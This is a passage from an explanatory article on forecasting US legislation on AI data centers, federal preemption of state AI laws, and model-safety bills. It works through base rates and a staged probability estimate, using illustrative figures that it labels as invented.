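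A law on data centers can still affect AI. If enough states stopped construction, companies would have less computing power for training and running models. Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow the industry much. Even a strict moratorium wouldn't set rules for how companies test models, and it wouldn't help the clerk if her employer's software ran on existing servers.

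Bills on model safety use a different vocabulary. A federal draft from June 2026 defines "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. These terms have little to do with a homeowner's anger about her electricity bill.

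The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is an exception because it combines demands made under several labels. Bernard reports that its moratorium could end only after Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. This combination could unite the homeowner, the clerk and people who fear a catastrophe, but it also gives lawmakers who support only one demand a reason to vote no.

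Laws on electricity rates, data center sites, model safety and layoffs therefore need separate forecasts. A rise in opposition to data centers makes laws on rates and sites more likely, but it is weak evidence about whether legislatures will pass laws on model safety or layoffs.

### Can the federal government override state laws?

The label also affects which state laws would survive federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, but the administration had tried other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July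 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. But a legal threat can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it with a weaker version in May, before any ruling. A forecaster who looked only at opinion in Colorado would have missed that pressure.

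U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years in their June draft of an AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. Their objections differed and few voters were following the subject, so the sponsors couldn't satisfy everyone by citing a poll.

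By November, the two sponsors' FRONTIER Act was the leading bill in the House. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed changing it to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

The frontier laws in California and New York deal with the subjects the bill would preempt, but a state law on electricity rates or water use doesn't appear to fall in any of the three areas. If Congress passed the bill without Trahan's change, states could lose much of their power to regulate the safety of AI models while keeping nearly all of their power over data centers. Concern about AI would then produce lasting laws when people expressed it to legislatures as concern about electricity bills, but might not when they expressed it directly.

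### Base rates, veto points and money

By the end of July, states had enacted 47 of the 473 data center measures that Bernard counted, a base rate of about 10%. His count includes resolutions, and some legislatures were still in session, so the final rate was probably a little different. The rate for new regulation was lower, because only 16 of the 47 measures imposed new rules on data centers, while 12 included collecting data or commissioning a study.

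The 10% applies to a single bill. If a state had five data center bills, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bills on the same subject aren't independent, though. Legislators often combine them or pass one and drop the rest, and Colorado's two competing bills both failed.

The base rate also comes from before the election, so new governors could raise it in 2027. But it already reflects the popularity of restricting data centers. Nearly all of the 473 bills were on the popular side, and about nine in ten still hadn't become law.

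The people who can stop a bill have more influence over whether it passes than the average voter does. In Maine in April, one person stopped a bill. Forecasters should list everyone with that power, such as committee chairs, party leaders and the governor, and find out what each has said about the bill. They should also list organized groups and how much each cares about the bill. OpenAI said after the election that it wanted clear rules for the industry, which suggests that companies may accept modest requirements in the hope of avoiding moratoriums.

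Campaign money pushes lawmakers in more than one direction. A candidate who paid for ads promising to restrict data centers will find it harder to drop the subject after winning. But Desjardins and Anderson note that political committees supporting the AI industry also spent heavily on their preferred candidates. Spending totals show how much each side cares, but not what any lawmaker has agreed to do.

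### From 86% support to a probability

In Cygnal's national poll, 86% of voters supported requiring AI data centers to pay for their own expansion of the electricity grid. How likely is Congress to make this law before the new Congress ends in January 2029?

To estimate the probability that the bill will pass, a forecaster has to estimate its chance of success at each remaining stage. Neither 86% nor 66% is that probability, because the 86% is the share of voters who support the idea, and the 66% from Matsusaka's study applies to individual legislators' votes on state laws that had already passed. The figures below are invented but plausible, and each is the chance of clearing that stage if the bill has cleared the one before.

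| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House passes a bill | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| The Senate passes it | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The bill becomes law | 4% | 13% | 32% |

The House gets the highest figures because Democrats will have a majority and many campaigned on the issue. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Senate Democrats stopped the Ratepayer Protection Act while they were in the minority, and Republicans could do the same to a stronger bill. The president champions data centers, but his administration has backed a voluntary pledge that data centers will cover their own power costs, so he might sign a bill with a similar aim.

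The bottom row is the product of the three figures above it. For the middle estimate, 0.75 × 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 0.13. The low and high estimates assume that the forecaster is too optimistic or too pessimistic at every stage. They are less extreme than they may seem, because a forecaster who misjudges how badly the parties want a deal will probably make the same mistake about the House, the Senate and the president.

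If the poll had found 60% support instead of 86%, the forecaster might lower the middle figures to 70%, 30% and 45%, and the chance of a law would fall from 13% to 9%. If the poll stayed at 86% and only the figure for the president's likely response changed, from 30% to 70%, the chance would rise from 8% to 18%. Under these assumptions, the change in the president's likely response affects the forecast more than the 26-point difference in public support.

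As of July 2026, Congress had passed none of its 43 data center bills, which is a reason not to put the probability of a law much higher. But Republicans controlled that Congress, and the bills ranged from subsidies to moratoriums, so this record doesn't rule out a law in the next Congress.

The estimate would change a great deal if enough Republicans signed on as co-sponsors to reach 60 votes in the Senate, but hardly at all after another national poll showing 86% support.
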